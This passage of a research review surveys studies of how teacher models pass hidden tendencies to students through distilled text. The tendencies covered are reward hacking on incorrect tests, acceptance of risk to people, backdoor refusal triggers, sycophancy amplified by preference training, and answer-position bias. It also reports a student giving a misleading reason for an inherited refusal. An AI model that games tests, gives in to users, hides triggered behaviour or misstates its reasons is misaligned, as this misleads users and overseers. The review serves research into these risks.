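Some of the rationales discuss the incorrect tests at length. One, written by GPT-4o-mini for a function that returns the smallest of three numbers, notes that a test expects 20 when the right result is 0. It discusses building in a workaround, but then proposes to "initially implement the correct logic first". Another, for a function that returns the largest of three numbers, includes a plan to favour the first number in certain cases, but the code that follows is ordinary and doesn't implement the plan.

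A reader could object that such rationales reveal the influence. If the teacher writes openly about passing bad tests, a student that learns to pass them has inherited a stated tendency, which a better filter would have caught. A language model classified 50% of the rationales as mentioning the test cases, 32% as stating an intention to pass them, and 20% as pointing out that one was wrong. The researchers also examined ten random samples and judged two suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent.

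The objection is partly right. An intention to pass the tests appears in about a third of the samples, and that alone might account for much of the effect. But programmers normally want their code to pass, so mentioning the tests isn't suspicious in itself. It is hard to say how much the encouragement added without the same count for solutions written under an ordinary prompt. None of the printed rationales mentions the encouraging prompt as a reason, but they do show its effect on the teacher's attention, much as a rationale might dwell on the merits of option B without mentioning that the user had suggested it.

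To test whether the student was responding to the content, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the samples from GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o hacked more after training without the encouraging prompt. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had often hacked before training, hacked less. These opposite results make sense if the honest code reduces hacking and the rationales increase it. The code could greatly reduce hacking in a model that often hacks, but it would have little to reduce in a model that rarely does, so the rationales would have the larger effect there.

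In all of these models, deleting the encouraging prompt led to more hacking than leaving it in. ariana_azarbal and colleagues take this as evidence that hidden signals between copies of the same model don't fully explain the effect. Such signals may still have contributed, since the largest increase was in GPT-4o-mini itself. In a later comment, ariana_azarbal writes that the suspicious reasoning and a hidden trace of the prompt probably both contribute, and that separating them is important. Researchers could have another model rewrite all the rationales, or train on the code alone, but neither test would be conclusive because much of any hidden trace is probably in the rationales too.

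A simpler check would be to keep only solutions whose rationales don't mention the tests. If this halved the number of mentions, the effect would shrink by 40% for GPT-4o-mini and by 70% for the other models, ariana_azarbal predicted. If that prediction is right, most of the effect in the other models comes from text that a reader could find.

The inherited trait is best described as a fixed preference. Every sample came from a prompt that pushed the teacher in the same direction, and after the prompt was removed, the student behaved somewhat as if it were still there. The theory predicts this for a cue that never varies. Surprisingly, the preference survived a filter that had removed every instance of the behaviour. It is unclear how common this is, because the experiment used only 146 samples and one kind of task, though the researchers saw the same effect in a multiple-choice version.

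### Putting the cue back

A student's response to a cue would show up only if the cue were present during the test. Lee and colleagues never included an answer in the test problems. The hacking experiment did test students with and without the encouraging prompt, but its conclusions concern how often the students hacked, not how much the prompt increased hacking. That prompt is also an explicit instruction, which a model is normally supposed to follow. A user's mistaken guess is a different kind of influence, and neither experiment exposed a student to one.

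The missing test would be easy to run on the two Qwen3-8B students. A researcher would add a wrong suggested answer to each MATH-500 problem and count how often each student gave that answer with and without the suggestion. A student that tends to write an answer early might copy the suggested one, or it might not, since none of its training prompts contained an answer. Lee and colleagues have released both sets of rationales, so anyone with the hardware to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model could retrain the students and run the test.

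## Experiments with teachers whose tendencies differ but whose answers are all correct

A teacher's tendencies can come from its training rather than its prompt. To test whether a student picks them up, researchers give the same ordinary questions to teachers with different tendencies, keep only the correct answers, and train one copy of the student on each teacher's text. The text contains no examples of the tendency for a correctness filter to remove.

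### Two versions of one teacher

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, made two versions of Qwen3-32B that differ in how readily they accept a risk to people for the sake of a goal. They trained each version to complete 22 unfinished sentences, with opposite endings for the two versions. For the sentence "When a change carries a two percent chance of injury, I", the harm-avoiding version learned to hold the change until the risk is gone, and the harm-accepting version learned to treat two percent as low enough to proceed. During training, they also pushed the model's internal activity towards the opposite ending, so that each version learned to resist that push.

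They checked the result on ManagerBench, a set of scenarios in which a model running an operation must choose between achieving its goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. The original Qwen3-32B avoided the harm in 50.6% of scenarios, the harm-accepting version in 24.9% and the harm-avoiding version in 56.3%. Neither version differed significantly from the original in its science scores or in how often it complied with harmful requests.

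The format of the training sentences could also change behaviour. In a pilot, the researchers trained one model to agree or disagree with statements about personality, and it became more willing to accept harm. A control model trained on neutral statements in the same format showed 59% to 68% of that shift. The researchers therefore switched to unfinished sentences and trained a new control on neutral ones, about choices such as whether to record a distance in metres or feet. The new control's harm-avoidance rate, 48.6%, did not differ significantly from the original model's.

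All four models then answered science and technical questions step by step. The researchers kept a question only if every model got it right at least once, which left 6,943 of the 16,364. They trained three copies of each student, one on the original teacher's responses and one on each altered version's responses. All three copies were trained with the same questions and procedure, and every answer in the training data was correct. The researchers also repeated the experiment with Mistral-Small-3.2-24B as the teacher.

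### What the students learned

The table shows the students' harm-avoidance rates. The gap is the percentage-point difference between the rates for students of the harm-avoiding and harm-accepting teachers, calculated before rounding.

| Teacher | Student | Before training | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% | 27.7 |
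| Qwen3-32B | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% | 23.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 18.9% | 25.1% | 34.2% | 15.2 |
| Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 30.8% | 26.6% | 44.3% | 13.6 |
| Mistral-Small | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 30.3% | 31.0% | 30.7% | 0.3 |
| Mistral-Small | Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 10.4% | 11.3% | 16.4% | 6.0 |

With Qwen3-32B as the teacher, all three students moved towards whichever version had taught them. The largest gaps are partly due to chance, as two further training runs gave smaller ones: 18.7 and 23.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B, and 18.6 and 16.7 points for Granite-4.1-8B. Over three runs, the gap averages 23.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 19.6 for Granite-4.1-8B, compared with 31.4 points between the teachers.

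If the original teacher, Qwen3-32B, is used as the unbiased source in the inheritance formula, the harm-accepting teacher lowered harm avoidance by 14.6 points in Qwen2.5-7B, 16.6 in Granite-4.1-8B and 6.1 in Ministral-8B. Granite's rate rose from 24.1% to 28.1% after training on the harm-accepting teacher's responses, but it rose much more after training on the original teacher's. Comparing only Granite's rates before and after training would have missed this effect, and might have suggested that the harm-accepting teacher made it slightly more careful.

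The students' rationales reflect the tendency without stating it. In one scenario, new delivery routes would halve delivery times but carry a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. Two Granite students listed much the same benefits and risks. The harm-accepting teacher's student called the chance of injury statistically low, said leading organisations already take such risks, and chose the new routes. The harm-avoiding teacher's student wrote that even a 5% chance was a significant ethical concern and kept the old routes. Read alone, either rationale would look like ordinary judgement.

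The inherited tendency was fairly specific, since the students' scores on two tests of compliance with harmful requests did not vary consistently with the teacher. The more careful students also gave up their goals more often when only property was at risk, so they had not simply learned to pay more attention to people. In those scenarios, Qwen2.5-7B pursued the goal 85.4% of the time after training on the harm-avoiding teacher and 95.3% after training on the harm-accepting one.

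Granite, an IBM model, does not share starting weights with Qwen3-32B, so the theorem about subliminal learning (the passing of traits through unrelated text) does not explain its result. Qwen2.5-7B is a weaker test of transfer between model families because it is an earlier Qwen model and shares most of its vocabulary with Qwen3.

The Mistral teachers had much less influence, although their harm-avoidance rates were 26.8 points apart. No student of the harm-accepting Mistral teacher differed significantly in harm avoidance from the matching student of the original. The little transfer that occurred came from the harm-avoiding teacher. Granite's three copies were almost identical. Tang and Yen did not isolate the cause. Ministral-8B also comes from Mistral, so a shared developer evidently doesn't guarantee strong transfer.

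The table also includes the two original teachers, whose tendencies nobody had altered. Qwen3-32B's harm-avoidance rate is 13.7 points higher than Mistral-Small's, and each student's rate was 13.7 to 18.9 points higher after training on Qwen3-32B than after training on Mistral-Small. This suggests that students can also inherit tendencies a teacher acquired in ordinary development. The evidence is weaker than the comparison between altered versions, because the two original models also differ in style, knowledge and which questions passed the filter.

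### Where the tendency sits in the text

To find what carried the tendency, the researchers compared the two altered teachers' predictions for each token in a response, given the text before it. A token is a *divergence token* if the teacher that wrote the response predicts it and the other teacher predicts a different one. About 2% of tokens were divergence tokens.

The most common divergence tokens are punctuation, formatting marks and small words such as "the" and "and", and none of the top 40 for either teacher relates to harm or safety. Whether a word is a divergence token depends as much on its context as on the word itself. For example, "how" is a divergence token in 35% of the places where it occurs in the harm-accepting teacher's responses, but in none of the places where it occurs in the harm-avoiding teacher's responses.

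Some of the words may come from how the researchers trained the teachers. "Spread" and "round" distinguish the harm-accepting teacher, while "hold", "outcome" and "alone" distinguish the harm-avoiding one. Each teacher's words appear in the endings it learned to write, such as the harm-accepting teacher's "round the risk down and take the clear benefit". Heavy training on 22 sentences seems to have carried some of their vocabulary into answers about science. A bias that arose gradually in a commercial model might affect its vocabulary less.

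The researchers then trained students with the divergence tokens masked, which kept those tokens in the students' input but excluded them from the loss. As a control, they masked the same number of other tokens at random.

| Student | Gap, nothing masked | Gap, random tokens masked | Gap, divergence tokens masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7 | 27.1 | 19.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 23.5 | 26.1 | 9.5 |

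Granite's masked gap is well below 16.7 points, the smallest gap in its three ordinary runs, so the divergence tokens probably carried much of the tendency. The result for Qwen2.5-7B is less convincing because its masked gap, 19.6 points, falls within the range of its ordinary runs. Masking also barely changed the harm-accepting teacher's Qwen2.5-7B student, which is the one a developer would want to fix. That student avoided harm in 31.7% of scenarios with masking and 31.0% without. Nearly all of the reduction in the gap came from the harm-avoiding teacher's student avoiding harm less often.

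A gap could remain because masking a word choice doesn't remove its effects on later text from the loss. If one teacher uses an unusual word and builds a sentence on it, the other teacher may predict the same later tokens because it is given the same beginning. The student still trains on a sentence that the other teacher would not have written. This would also limit how well masking works against a cue that nudges reasoning, since one early choice of fact can shape several later steps. The method is also hard to apply in practice because it needs predictions from two contrasting teachers, and most developers have only the one they are using.

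### Rewriting the text, diluting it and training again

Rewriting the teacher's responses with another model does not require a second teacher. Tang and Yen had each of the three untrained students paraphrase the responses while keeping the final answer line, then trained all three students on each set of paraphrases. In all nine combinations, the harm-avoiding teacher's student remained significantly more careful than the harm-accepting teacher's. The gap varied widely. It was 26.5 points when Granite rewrote the text for Qwen2.5-7B and 3.7 points when Ministral-8B rewrote the text for a copy of itself.

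These paraphrases stayed close to the originals. After Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the text, more than 90% of the words at divergence positions were still present, and 63% to 66% were still divergence tokens, compared with 6% to 12% of words from randomly chosen positions. A freer rewrite might remove more of the tendency but could also introduce errors into the steps.

The rewriter can also add a tendency. When Qwen2.5-7B trained on the original teacher's responses, its harm-avoidance rate fell by 14.5 points if Ministral-8B had reworded them and rose by 18.6 points if Granite had. The difference between the two rewriters' effects is larger than any gap between the two altered teachers' students. A developer who rewrites rationales to remove one bias would therefore have to test the student for others.

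Diluting the data by replacing some of the harm-accepting teacher's responses with the original teacher's worked better. With half replaced, Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose from 31.0% to 47.4%, which is statistically indistinguishable from its rate after training only on the original teacher's responses. Granite needed three quarters of the responses replaced. This remedy requires the developer to have another teacher without the tendency.

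After distillation, the researchers trained the students to prefer the safer response in each of 5,000 pairs from a public safety dataset. This raised harm avoidance in every student but did not remove the difference between students of different teachers.

| Student | Teacher | Before preference training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 45.6% | 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harm-accepting | 31.0% | 39.3% |
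| Granite-4.1-8B | Original | 44.7% | 72.5% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Harm-accepting | 28.1% | 65.5% |

The difference shrank from 16.6 to 7.0 points in Granite but only from 14.6 to 12.8 in Qwen2.5-7B. Preference pairs written to resemble the ManagerBench scenarios did not remove it either. Fine-tuning on safe responses alone, without the less safe alternatives, lowered harm avoidance to between 3% and 8% and made the students comply with harmful requests more often.

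### A weakness that no training example displays

Accepting a stated risk is a judgement about something relevant to the decision, whereas following a cue means responding to something the model should ignore. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) studied how easily an irrelevant passage disrupts a model's reasoning, a tendency closer to following a cue.

They take a question that the model can solve and cut the model's rationale short. They then add "Wait. Let me think" and a passage from the same model's rationale for a different question, and the model continues from there. If it carries on with the wrong problem, its answer will be wrong. The *recovery rate* is the share of cases in which it returns to the original question and answers it correctly.

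Models that score well on benchmarks can still be bad at recovering from an inserted passage. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest average of 15 models on mathematics benchmarks, 82.6%, but recovered only 33.4% of the time on problems that all 15 models could reliably solve. QwQ-32B averaged 80.5% on the benchmarks and recovered 79.7% of the time, while Qwen3-32B averaged 81.0% and recovered 71.8% of the time. The source of the inserted passage made little difference. AM-Thinking recovered 33.9% of the time when the passages came from other models.

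The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on correct mathematics solutions from each of these three teachers, with no inserted passages. From training step 300 onwards, AM-Thinking's students recovered significantly less often than the other teachers' students, although they solved about as many ordinary problems. In a further experiment with 7-billion-parameter students, the difference was significant at every checkpoint. These experiments compared one weak teacher with two better ones, so they do not show that students would reproduce smaller differences.

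Of these experiments, this one comes closest to cue-driven bias. The tendency concerns what distracts the model, and the students acquired it even though no training example displays it. Every solution reaches the right answer, and none contains a foreign passage. By analogy, training on correct answers from a teacher that is easily swayed by users' suggestions might make a student easily swayed too, even if the training prompts contain no suggestions.

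The analogy is imperfect. The distraction is a long digression in the model's own reasoning, not an answer proposed in the user's message. The test counts wrong answers of any kind, not movement towards a particular one. It also doesn't measure whether the model acknowledges the digression in its rationale, so it can't show whether the influence is unstated.

The students may also have learned from visible habits in the teacher's rationales. Most models recovered more often when the researchers left the opening paragraph of the rationale in place, where models tend to restate the question. AM-Thinking's recovery rate rose from 33.4% to 57.1%, and Qwen3-32B's from 71.8% to 83.5%, while QwQ-32B's barely changed. A teacher that seldom returns to the question, or seldom abandons a failed approach, gives its students few examples of either. Li and Goyal did not test whether such habits explain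 the transfer. If the habits do explain it, a developer could find the problem, which a correctness filter would miss, by counting them in the training text.

Reinforcement learning removed the inherited weakness. The researchers had AM-Thinking's two smaller students attempt mathematics problems and rewarded them for correct answers. Recovery improved by 15.3% to 28.9%, which closed the gap with the other teachers' students. The researchers suggest that a model's own attempts contain many mistakes, so it earns rewards for recovering from them, whereas a teacher's filtered solutions mostly show success. The same training may not help students resist wrong suggestions, because they would get practice at this only if the training prompts included some.

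When the researchers trained 3-billion-parameter students on 600 or 800 carefully selected solutions, checkpoints with nearly the same benchmark scores had very different recovery rates. The rates were much more stable with about 8,000 solutions. An inheritance experiment with a few hundred rationales could therefore find a difference between two students that depends mostly on when training stopped.

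### When filtered text blocks a failure

Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* that the distillation method determined whether students acquired a weakness. They used models that read images as well as text, training a 2-billion-parameter student with an 8-billion-parameter teacher from the same family. On geometry problems, the teacher finished its answer within the length limit only 78% of the time. The table shows how often students finished theirs after training on 900 problems.

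| Training | Finished answers |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| All of the teacher's text | 69% |
| Teacher's text that reached an answer, right or wrong | 74% |
| Teacher's text that reached the right answer | 76% |
| On-policy distillation | 63% |
| Teacher's text that reached the right answer, then on-policy distillation | 62% |

Training on filtered text taught the student to finish its answers. On-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores the student's own text, undid that. Accuracy was also higher with filtered text (48.1%) than with on-policy distillation (40.2%). On questions about charts, where the teacher finished 99% of its answers, the two methods were about equally accurate.

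To see whether the teacher was responsible, Yang and colleagues had it continue responses that on-policy students had failed to finish. Given 512 more tokens from the point where the text had run out of space, the teacher reached an answer only 3% of the time. Its probability of stopping was below 0.1% at every position in these unfinished responses. The teacher scoring a rambling student would therefore keep rambling too. The researchers do not claim that this is the cause, because the unfinished responses may come from harder problems. The student also ended on-policy distillation about where it had started, so the training failed to correct a weakness but did not create it.

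The filter worked here because unfinished responses have no answer line, so it removed every example of the failure. Requiring any answer, right or wrong, achieved most of the benefit. A suggestion that happens to be right produces correct, finished responses, which would pass both filters.

On-policy distillation doesn't always transfer more of a teacher's tendency than training on its text does. In a further experiment, Tang and Yen used it to train Qwen2.5-7B and Granite on the same science questions, with the Qwen3-32B teachers. Averaged over three runs, the gap between the students of the harm-avoiding and harm-accepting teachers was 7.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 9.1 for Granite. These gaps show that a student can pick up a tendency without training on any text its teacher wrote. They are less than half as large as the averages for training on the teachers' text, but the two methods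 used different learning rates and numbers of updates, so the comparison doesn't establish that a teacher's scores transfer less of its tendency than its text does.

### A trigger that text did not pass on

In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) tested a tendency that appears only in response to a particular input. They trained Qwen and Gemma teachers to refuse any request containing a trigger, such as the made-up word "BadMagic", and to behave normally otherwise. The teachers refused at least 98.5% of requests with a trigger. The teachers then answered 3,000 ordinary questions or continued lists of numbers, and the researchers did not deliberately insert the trigger.

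Some students trained on the resulting text, and others on the teacher's probabilities for the 1,000 most likely tokens at each position in that text. Students trained on text refused an average of 1.7% of requests with a trigger, slightly less than the 2.2% for untrained models. Students trained on probabilities refused 20.5%. The highest rate, 85.5%, came from a Gemma student trained on probabilities, with a trigger made of common words that also occurred separately in the training questions. The same model refused 1.5% both before training and after training on text.

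Refusal counts could miss a weaker effect. For that Gemma model, the researchers also measured the probability of the teacher's standard refusal sentence after a trigger, averaged over the triggers. The per-token probability rose from about 4% before training to 25% after training on the teacher's answers, and to 56% after training on the teacher's probabilities. The rise to 25% may reflect a small amount of transfer that did not show up as refusals. The researchers did not repeat this measurement with a teacher that had no trigger, so the rise could also be a general effect of fine-tuning on such answers.

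Students that inherited the refusal sometimes gave a reason for it. One declined to write a database query containing "BadMagic", saying that the word was not valid syntax. The training text had not taught it that explanation. A student can therefore inherit a response to a cue and mention the cue, but give a misleading explanation of why the cue matters.

Knowledge passed through text much more easily than the trigger did. A Qwen student with 0.6 billion parameters scored 57.3% on school science questions after training on unrelated answers from a teacher that had studied similar questions, and 49.2% when the same teacher had not studied them. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that broad knowledge changes what a teacher writes in many places, whereas learning a trigger changes almost nothing it writes when the trigger is absent. Most of their comparisons rest on a single training run, and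 the training text consisted of short answers and number lists rather than rationales.

Their explanation would also account for the different result in the harm experiment. Willingness to accept harm also appears only in certain situations, but it passed through text even though the science questions contained none of those situations. The results may differ because of how the researchers trained the teachers. Half of the refusing teachers' training examples were ordinary requests with ordinary answers, which taught those models to keep the rest of their behavior unchanged. The harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers had no such examples, and their wording differed even in answers about science.

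A teacher that defers to users probably falls between these cases. Its developer did not train it to write identically whenever no one makes a suggestion, so the tendency could affect its ordinary rationales, perhaps in how firmly it defends a conclusion or how readily it reconsiders one. If the tendency does not affect them, a student trained on text without suggestions would have little to learn it from.

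## Synthetic-data studies of suggested answers and answer position

Nobody appears to have published a matched comparison in which students train on rationales that don't mention a cue, such as a suggested answer or an option's position, and are then tested with the same cue. Of the several studies that come close, some use sycophantic teachers but train students on text other than rationales, and others examine answer positions without training a student.

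*Thought Branches* (2025) examines how a hint affects the teacher's reasoning, using rationales that a model wrote with a hint in its prompt but that never mention the hint. When the researchers moved sentences from these rationales to a prompt without the hint, the model gave the hinted answer more often. The effect usually grew gradually as they moved more sentences. The word "Wait" also appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint, so a student trained on such text would see fewer examples of a model stopping to reconsider. Varying the hint at random would not cancel out this reduction. The researchers did not train a student to test how it would be affected.

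### Preference pairs from two models

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study of suggested answers. Its main student was OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developer releases a saved copy, or checkpoint, from each training stage. In one stage, the student trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". For about half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one, on the assumption that the larger model's response is better.

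The researchers measured sycophancy by asking 1,000 MMLU questions that every model in the study could answer correctly. After each correct answer, the user objected in one of 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." The sycophancy rate is the share of answers that changed from right to wrong. Chua and Evans had found that models almost never mention this kind of objection as a reason for changing their answer. The rate doesn't subtract how often a model would change its answer after a neutral message, so it isn't quite a bias rate.

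The student's rate rose from 12.5% before this stage to 31.6% after it. When the researchers trained only on the pairs from the two Qwen models, it reached 38.1% (the paper's main text gives 35%). Qwen3-32B's rate was 13.6% and Qwen3-0.6B's was 0.6%, so the student became nearly three times as sycophantic as its more sycophantic teacher. When they swapped the labels so that the small model's responses were the chosen ones, the student's rate fell to 0.6%.

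### Why a contrast can amplify a bias

A student that imitates a teacher perfectly ends up with the teacher's rate. A student that trains on pairs learns how the two teachers differ, and it can go further in that direction than either of them. The training method here was direct preference optimization (DPO), whose loss for each pair is:

L = −log σ(β [log (π(chosen) ÷ π₀(chosen)) − log (π(rejected) ÷ π₀(rejected))])

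Here π is the probability the student gives to a response, π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the student close to its starting point. The loss falls as the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one.

If one model, C, writes every chosen response and another, R, writes every rejected one, the student minimises the loss by scoring each response according to how much likelier C is to write it than R. Its probability for a response y is then proportional to:

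π₀(y) × [p_C(y) ÷ p_R(y)]^(1/β)

Suppose that C gives in to a user's objection 10% of the time and R does so 1% of the time, while the student starts at 10%. Imitating C would leave the student at 10%. DPO with a β of 1 multiplies the probability of giving in by 10 ÷ 1 = 10 and the probability of holding firm by 90 ÷ 99 = 0.91. The student's odds of giving in rise from 1:9 to 11:9, a rate of 55%. A larger β would produce a smaller rise. The effect depends on the ratio between the teachers' rates, so even a teacher that rarely gives in can produce a student that often does.

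This calculation assumes that the training pairs include users' objections. The real pairs almost never included them, so the student must also have generalised from other differences between the teachers' responses.

### How well the ratio predicts the student

Blank and colleagues trained 15 more students on pairs from nine models in the Qwen3, OLMo-2 and Llama 3 families. Every student had a sycophancy rate of 12.5% before training. The log ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. The table shows some of the pairs.

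| Chosen responses from | Rejected responses from | Log-ratio | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 3.1 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 2.2 | 36.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (44.9%) | Llama-3.2-1B (24.2%) | 0.6 | 22.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | 0.5 | 17.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (26.3%) | Llama-3.2-1B (24.2%) | 0.1 | 21.9% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | −0.2 | 24.5% |
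| OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | −3.1 | 0.6% |

The ratio matters more than the chosen model's own rate. Qwen3-14B gives in 5.3% of the time, but its responses, paired with Qwen3-0.6B's, produced a student that gives in 36.5% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B gives in 44.9% of the time, and its responses produced a student that gives in 22.2% of the time.

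The fit is weaker evidence of inheritance than it looks, because larger models in these families tend to be more sycophantic, and a student that learns to write like a larger model could become more sycophantic for other reasons. Two pairs help separate these explanations because the smaller model in each is more sycophantic. With the OLMo-2 models, the student became more sycophantic when the more sycophantic model wrote the chosen responses, as the theory predicts. The opposite happened with Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-4B. The student's sycophancy reached 24.5% when the less sycophantic 14B model wrote the chosen responses and fell to 6.6% when the 4B model did. The two teachers' sycophancy differs by only 1.4 points, so something else must have caused the student's 18-point difference.

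The two smallest Llama models also have almost equal rates, and their student's rate still rose from 12.5% to 21.9%. If that pair serves as the unbiased source, about 16 of the 26 points gained from the original Qwen pair could be inherited. This estimate is rough because the pairs come from different model families.

The researchers also fine-tuned the student on the chosen responses alone, as in ordinary rationale distillation. The rate rose to 21.3%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's, although the learning rate was five times as high. Six other methods that use both chosen and rejected responses raised it to between 32% and 45%. Imitating chosen responses therefore seems less risky than training on both kinds. The experiment doesn't show how much of the rise to 21.3% came from the teachers, because no matching student imitated a less sycophantic source.

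A developer can reduce the contrast by drawing both kinds of response from many models. In the other half of OLMo's pairs, GPT-4.1 picked better and worse models from a pool of 23. Training on those pairs alone produced a rate of 21.1%. Tülu-3-8B, a student built on Llama-3.1-8B, showed the same pattern. Its developer's own pairs, drawn from a mixed pool, lowered its rate from 11.4% to 7.0%, while pairs from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B on the same prompts raised it to 27.0%.

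### Nothing in the pairs to filter out

A reader of the OLMo pairs would find no sycophancy to remove. Only 4% contain more than one exchange, and the user corrects a fact in just 11. Claude Sonnet 5 rated how far each response endorsed the user's views, and found agreement in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false belief, that response was the chosen one 10.6% of the time.

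Blank and colleagues then tried to use the model's internal activity to find the responsible pairs. They recorded how this activity changed during DPO and removed the pairs whose two responses differed in a similar way. Earlier researchers had reduced another unwanted behaviour by 63% by removing 30,000 pairs with this method, but removing 60,000 had no effect on sycophancy. Blank and colleagues also used a different method to select the 25,000 pairs that best matched an instruction to yield to social pressure. With OLMo's training settings, a student trained on those pairs was no more sycophantic than one trained on 25,000 random pairs.

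The influence seems to come from many examples across the whole set, each contributing a little. The rate was 14.3% for a student trained on 10,000 random Qwen pairs, 27.3% for 50,000 and 33.0% for 100,000. An experiment with a few hundred or a few thousand rationales might therefore miss a bias that appears when a company trains on 800,000.

OLMo and Qwen models do not share starting weights, so the theorem about subliminal learning can't explain the result. The training text consisted of responses to general prompts, so the study doesn't show what happens when a student learns from step-by-step reasoning. Because the test required a single letter with no rationale, the study also doesn't show whether the student would mention the objection.

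### Objections that name an answer

The main results cover only objections that don't propose an alternative. The researchers also tried six objections that name a wrong option, which are closer to a user's suggested answer, and did not see the same rise in how often the models gave in. OLMo gave in to these 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% after it, so its rate had almost no room to increase. Tülu's rate had room to increase but fell from 71.4% to 59.7% after training on the Qwen pairs, even as its rate for the other objections more than doubled.

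One possible reason is that the two teachers responded similarly to this cue. Qwen3-32B gave in to named answers 54.0% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B 59.1%, so there was little difference to amplify. Two models can differ greatly in how they respond to doubt but hardly at all in how they respond to a suggested answer, so a developer choosing a safe pair of teachers would have to test them on each cue separately.

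A smaller experiment found transfer through text with no meaningful content. In *Subliminal Corruption*, Vir and Bhatnagar (2025) trained a copy of GPT-2 to agree with users' false statements and had it write sequences of random numbers. A second copy, trained beforehand to correct such statements, gave sycophantic answers about 94% of the time after fine-tuning on 250 of these sequences. Training on more sequences barely changed the rate. All the models started from the same GPT-2 weights, the condition under which theory predicts such transfer. The evidence is weak because the researchers scored sycophancy by how closely the text resembled reference answers, using a small text-similarity model. That score can change just because a student's writing gets worse, and the same students also did worse on tests of truthfulness, reasoning and coherence.

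### Where generated questions put the right answer

Position bias can also enter synthetic data when a teacher writes whole multiple-choice questions, because the teacher sets the position of the right answer. A correctness filter can't detect a preference for some positions, because the answers marked correct are right wherever they appear.

Karch, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Collection Worth My LLM's Time?*, had GPT-4o write multiple-choice questions from doctoral theses, Wikipedia articles and model-written text. In all three sets, GPT-4o put the right answer at B or C about 80% of the time. Because the questions were meant for testing models, the researchers asked each one four times, with the right answer in a different position each time.

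Other models favour different answer positions. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (Tang, Duan and Cai, 2026) compared where ten language models put the right answer in questions about school subjects and news articles, and also tested five models that can read images. Llama models usually favoured A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models favoured B, and Gemini models favoured B and C. Almost all of them underused D. Asking for a roughly equal spread helped, and DeepSeek-Reasoner and Gemini-3-Pro came close to an equal spread on two of the three tasks, but smaller models still struggled. Removing the letters made the spread less even, because the models then put the right answer first more often.

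Neither study trained a student on the questions, but a student trained on them would probably learn a fixed preference for certain answer positions. If B and C each hold the right answer 40% of the time and A and D 10% each, a student that is unsure can lower its loss by favouring B and C. Its accuracy on a balanced test might not reveal this bias, because always answering B would score 25%, the same as random guessing. On further questions from the same generator, always answering B would score 40%, so the bias would look like an ability to answer the questions.

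Shuffling the options of finished questions evens out how often each letter is correct, but traces of the original order may survive. Tang, Duan and Cai could predict the position of the right answer better than chance from a model's internal activity while it was still writing the question, before any options existed. By altering that activity in Llama-3.2-3B, they moved the right answer from A to B in up to about 22% of cases. They did not test whether the wording of the finished question also reveals the position, which is what would matter for a student model.

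Balanced letter counts also don't rule out other tendencies. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained teachers on opinion questions, then trained students on the teachers' work on ordinary tasks. The teachers chose each letter about equally often on MMLU, yet their value preferences passed to the students.

### Students of an order-averaged teacher

A student can avoid inheriting a teacher's sensitivity to answer order if it trains on the teacher's decisions averaged over different orders. In *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing*, Liusie, Fathullah and Gales (2024) asked the teacher each question with the options in every possible order, 24 of them for four options, and averaged the probability it gave to each answer. The student saw the options in one order and trained to match the average. The theory predicts the same result for a cue that varies at random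 and is hidden from the student.

Order sensitivity is the average difference between a model's probabilities under two orders, where 0 means that order has no effect and 1 is the maximum. On a task of choosing the more coherent of two summaries, the teacher, FlanT5-11B, had a sensitivity of 0.42 and an accuracy of 61.6%. A student with 330 million parameters, about a thirtieth of the teacher's size, had a sensitivity of 0.04 and an accuracy of 65.1%.

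The method worked less well on reading comprehension. Llama-2-7B's sensitivity was 0.67, and averaging over orders raised its accuracy from 61.2% to 68.3%. The best student's accuracy was only 47.9%, and three others scored about 27%, so close to chance that low sensitivity means little for them. When the researchers also gave the best student one of the teacher's biased answers to correct, its accuracy rose to 68.1%, but its sensitivity also rose, from 0.11 to 0.25. The student probably picked up some of the teacher's sensitivity to order from that answer.

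A developer without access to the teacher's probabilities can approximate their average by repeatedly shuffling the options and recording the teacher's answer each time. In one test, the benefit levelled off at 32 answers per question. The study doesn't measure inheritance, because no student trained on decisions from a single order and the students produced no rationales. There is also no obvious way to average 24 different explanations as a developer can average answers.

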